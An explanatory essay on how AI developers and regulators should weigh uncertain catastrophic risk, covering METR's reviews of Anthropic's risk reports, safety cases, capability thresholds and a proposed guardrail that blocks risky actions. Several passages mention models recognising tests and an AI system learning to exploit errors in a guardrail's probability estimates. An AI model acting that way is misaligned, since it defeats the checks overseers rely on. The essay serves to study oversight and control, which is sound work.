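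The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their best guess was therefore close to Anthropic's, but their interval was much wider. They based their review, which they described as relatively lightweight, only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

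A reassuring risk report is weak evidence of safety if its methods might miss a higher risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is 10% and an 80% chance that it is 0.1%. The reader expects a reassuring report 95% of the time if the risk is low and 70% of the time if it is high. After such a report, the chance of the high risk falls only from 20% to 16%. The median is still 0.1%, but the mean is 1.6%, so a safety measure that breaks even at 1% is justified. A risk can therefore be "probably low" and still warrant protection. Neither Anthropic's label nor METR's agreement with it shows whether the mean is above a particular break-even point.

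Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic's low risk rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, so a low rating on these grounds has to be justified again for each new model, while one based on good safeguards could still hold.

METR (2026) also concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research and development. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

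Reviewers saw much more confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The reviewers therefore did not get a narrow interval from their greater access, and outside readers, who can't see most of that evidence, should have an even wider one.

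### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

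A company that decides by expected value doesn't need an incident before it acts. Suppose the flaw in case B has a 10% chance of existing, six weeks of extra work has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists, and finding it saves 8 units. The work is then worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 8 = 0.24 units for a single release, and more if the company plans several. A delay that loses less than that is justified on the mean, but only because the developer can still learn something about the risk.

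In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay. Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 6% of its length. If that is right, the delay gives the rest of the world little extra time to prepare, and its value depends mostly on what Anthropic's own staff learn and fix before January.

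### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harms. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a developer may give a probability distribution, a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros, or just a word such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer that chooses a word can comply without stating a mean or an interval.

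The Code requires developers to allow for uncertainty by leaving a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must cover later improvements in a model's abilities, tests that miss some of what it can do, and safeguards that people may circumvent. Suppose the acceptable risk is 2% per release and the mean is 1% in both case A and case B. Without a margin, both products pass. If the developer applies no margin in A but triples the mean in B because so much is unknown, B's figure rises to 3% and it fails. A margin that grows with uncertainty therefore works like an upper-bound rule, while a fixed margin only makes the limit stricter for every product.

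Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks often leave out the margin. They also found little guidance on how to present an estimate so that officials can use it without overlooking its uncertainty.

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these laws sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe or specifies which point of an interval developers should compare with such a limit. But published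 frameworks let outsiders see which rule a company has chosen, and incident reports may eventually provide some of the missing data.

### Thresholds for abilities and thresholds for risk

Older industries state acceptable risks in numbers, as civil aviation does with its limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between these limits as far as is reasonably practicable. An estimate ranging from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 would cover all three zones, so the choice between the mean and an upper bound could decide which rules apply.

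AI developers mostly use capability thresholds rather than a mean or upper bound. These thresholds specify what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Amazon's threshold covers models that would help a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable new weaknesses. Meta starts from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. Some other companies had not specified any cyber threshold.

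A capability is only one part of a risk. The same model might be much more dangerous in a year with many active criminal groups than in a year with few. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise. Developers would first set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, then work out which capabilities would exceed it. They would base individual release decisions mainly on those capabilities, because risk estimates are still unreliable. This is practical, but developers must then choose between the mean and the upper bound earlier, when they set the capability thresholds. Suppose the acceptable added risk is 0.3%, and experts think a certain capability would add between 0.05%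 and 1%, with a mean of 0.2%. A company that uses the mean will permit the capability without further safeguards, but one that uses the upper bound will not. Readers therefore can't tell from a capability threshold's wording how much caution, if any, went into setting it.

Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can see a model approaching them. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked uncertainties with a probability attached to each link. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model can write convincing personal phishing messages on a large scale. An attack succeeds 3% of the time if the model has this ability and 1% if it doesn't, so the mean success rate is 1.8%. The model then tests positive for the ability, on a test that 90% of models with the ability and 20% of those without it would also test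 positive on. The probability that the model has the ability rises to 75% and the mean success rate to 2.5%, which would take the model over a 2% threshold.

The network shows which assumption changed the result, but it doesn't supply the 40% or the 3%. It also produces a mean, so anyone who wants the width of the interval to affect the decision has to add a separate rule.

Many developers avoid the question of total risk by estimating marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds to a baseline such as an earlier model or a competitor's. If each new model is allowed to be up to 20% riskier than the last, the tenth can be about six times as risky as the starting point, even though every release passed. Ziosi and colleagues warn about this gradual increase. They also list as an unsolved problem how developers should choose between conflicting aims when uncertainty is high and many effects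 are hard to measure. Cost–benefit analysis works badly when nobody can quantify the harms. Climate planners instead test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. This method has not yet been tried much on frontier AI.

All these methods need a list of what could go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the list for AI is badly incomplete. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. However carefully analysts calculate an interval from the first two groups, it leaves out the third.

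Their remedy is for one team to write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Separating the teams should help, because people who have written a vivid story may find it too plausible. Carpenter and colleagues think that detail can also make people less pessimistic, because it shows how many things would have to go wrong.

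### How sure is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its conclusion is often a plain statement, such as "the risk is acceptable", with no indication of how confident anyone should be in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, tried to attach probabilities to the parts of such an argument. They found this difficult, though the attempt could help improve the argument.

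Doubt about a safety argument can matter more than the risk limit it is meant to establish, as in the conservative method for safety-critical software. If a developer is 95% sure that the risk is at most 0.1% and can defend no other belief about it, the worst-case mean is about 5.1%. Reducing the limit to 0.01% would leave the mean at about 5%, while raising the confidence to 99% would lower it to about 1.1%.

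Confidence in a safety case is hard to judge because its parts may depend on each other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely", and gives four supporting arguments. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and an examination of the current models' actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

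To see how the four arguments might combine, suppose the odds start out even, each "unlikely" divides them by four, and each "somewhat unlikely" divides them by two. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 64, a probability of 1.5%, which fits "very unlikely". If they all depend on the same evidence, together they are no stronger than the best one alone, and the probability is 20%. The truth probably lies between these figures. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from tests of the current models and perhaps from experience with earlier ones.

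Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases do not aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. They recommend modelling the risk first and using that model as evidence in the safety case. They also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm requirements that a system must meet in specified conditions. AI developers can't yet meet many such requirements, because nobody can predict an AI model's behaviour from its design as an engineer can with a valve. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has identified, so it may create a false sense of safety.

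### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same problem as developers, but they act more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early on weak evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm arrives and some measures may come too late to work.

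Jackson and colleagues describe how quickly evidence can age. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms, but still had to direct much of the operation. By November Anthropic had found a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. A rule based on a thorough study of the first case would have been out of date before it took effect.

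The expected loss from waiting depends on this speed. If a hazard's expected loss is steady at 0.1 units a month, waiting a year for better evidence means an expected loss of 1.2 units. If it starts at 0.1 units a month but doubles every four months, the expected loss over the year is 3.7 units. A measure that costs 2 units and would prevent all of this loss is worth adopting at once in the second case but not in the first. An official who uses the mean can reach either answer without treating early action or delay as the default.

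Deciding in advance what evidence will trigger which measure can reduce the dilemma. Carpenter and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "if-then" commitments, under which a developer would shut down a model that showed certain dangerous abilities. Such commitments save time because nobody has to argue about the response after the evidence arrives. They work less well when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for Opus 4, unless they also specify what to do if the tests are inconclusive.

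### A guardrail that trusts the most cautious plausible theory

Some researchers want to build a cautious rule into AI systems themselves. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it and blocks the action if the probability of harm might exceed a limit. This requires a set of theories about how the world works, each of which makes its own prediction of harm and has a posterior probability based on the evidence so far.

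They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The mean of the members' predictions could be too low if that member is in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic prediction would be safe, but one foolish member could then block everything. As a compromise, the proposed guardrail takes the most pessimistic prediction among the members who could still plausibly be right.

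To decide who is plausible, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The harm bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory), over the theories kept

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, this bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof works because the true theory's posterior has at most a δ probability of ever falling below δ times its prior.

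Case B has two theories, one with the flaw and one without it. The mean risk is 1%, so a guardrail that uses the mean with a limit of 2% permits the release. The cautious guardrail keeps the flaw theory as long as its probability is at least α, so its bound on the risk is 10% and it blocks the release. Each clean trial that is as risky as a release makes the flaw theory less probable. Once the theory's probability falls below α, the guardrail drops it and the bound falls to zero.

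| α | Clean trials before the guardrail permits a release | Chance that a flawed product passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 43% |
| 1% | 23 | 8.9% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 0.9% |

These results fit the theorem. The flaw has a prior of 10%, so an α just under 0.5% should limit the chance of wrongly dismissing a real flaw to 5%, and the actual figure is 4.2%. But the table also shows a practical difficulty, which is that the guardrail blocks the releases that would provide evidence about the flaw. The developer has to get that evidence elsewhere, such as from trials in which an accident would do little harm. If the flaw stays dormant during trials, its probability never falls and the guardrail never permits a release.

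The bound becomes much less useful when there are many theories. To be 95% sure of keeping a true theory whose prior is one in a million, α must be below 1 in 20 million. The guardrail will then keep many far-fetched theories, and for almost any action at least one of them may predict disaster.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler version for repeated, independent observations. It scores each theory by multiplying its probability by the harm it predicts, then uses the highest-scoring theory's prediction as the bound. With enough data, the bound is at least as high as the true risk, but it may stay far too high. In case B, the no-flaw theory always scores zero because it predicts no harm, so the guardrail picks the flaw theory however many clean trials there have been. If a product without the flaw had a 0.1% risk instead of none, the guardrail would switch theories after 24 clean trials.

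When the observations are not independent, this simpler version needs a correction that can make the result useless. In case B, the highest product is 0.1 × 10%, or 1%. For 95% confidence, the correction divides this by 0.05 times the flaw's prior of 0.1, which gives an upper bound of 200% on the probability of harm.

They tested the guardrails on a simulated gambler who chooses between ten actions with unknown average payouts. A payout above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and each setting was run for 10,000 games. With α close to zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the gambler rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the gambler often died. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the mean, sometimes better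 and sometimes worse.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule is better than the mean. It does show that the limit matters as much as the rule. When the limit was 10% per action, the gambler often died even with a guardrail that used the true probabilities, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk together have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

Bengio's blog post about the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, lists excessive caution first among the open questions. Another is how to calculate the probabilities for a realistic set of theories. Neural networks would have to approximate these probabilities, and the AI system proposing the actions might learn to exploit any mistakes the networks make. Because the guardrail checks each action, it has the advantage of not depending on tests before release, which a model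 might recognise.

### The case against precaution

Safeguards and delays also cause losses, and these are uncertain too. Suppose a model has the risk in case B, so releasing it brings an expected loss of 1 unit and at worst 10. There is also a 5% chance that releasing it would prevent a loss of 60 units, for example by helping to stop an epidemic. Withholding it therefore brings an expected loss of 3 units and at worst 60.

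| What the developer compares | Loss from releasing | Loss from withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of both | 1 | 3 | Release |
| Upper end for harm, mean for benefits | 10 | 3 | Withhold |
| Upper ends of both | 10 | 60 | Release |

The second row is the usual form of precaution, and it is inconsistent without a reason to treat harms and benefits differently. One possible reason is that a catastrophe is permanent, while a company that delays a model can still release it next year. That is a good argument for a short delay, but it is weaker if many people would die in the meantime, since their deaths would also be permanent. The different treatment may also be fair if the developer receives much of the benefit and strangers bear most of the harm.

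A rule that applies whenever someone cannot rule out a danger may also never stop applying. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses. A new model may appear before the tests are finished, and the old results may not apply to it. Anthropic found that determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. According to ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have since saturated. Models score too close to the maximum for these tests to distinguish between them, so the tests can no longer show that a model lacks the ability.

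At that point a company can keep the safeguards indefinitely, argue that they make the ability safe, or change the threshold. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its two reports of 2026. Such changes can be reasonable, because early thresholds were often vague. But a limit that a company can change when its models get close to it offers less protection than one that a regulator sets.

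Safeguards with small downsides are the easiest to defend against these objections. If a classifier wrongly blocks a few biologists, Anthropic can check who they are and exempt them through a system it has set up. A company cannot make a similar exception for patients who would have benefited from a model it never released. The larger a precaution's downsides, the more a developer needs an estimate of how likely the danger is, and the less it helps to know only that nobody has ruled it out.
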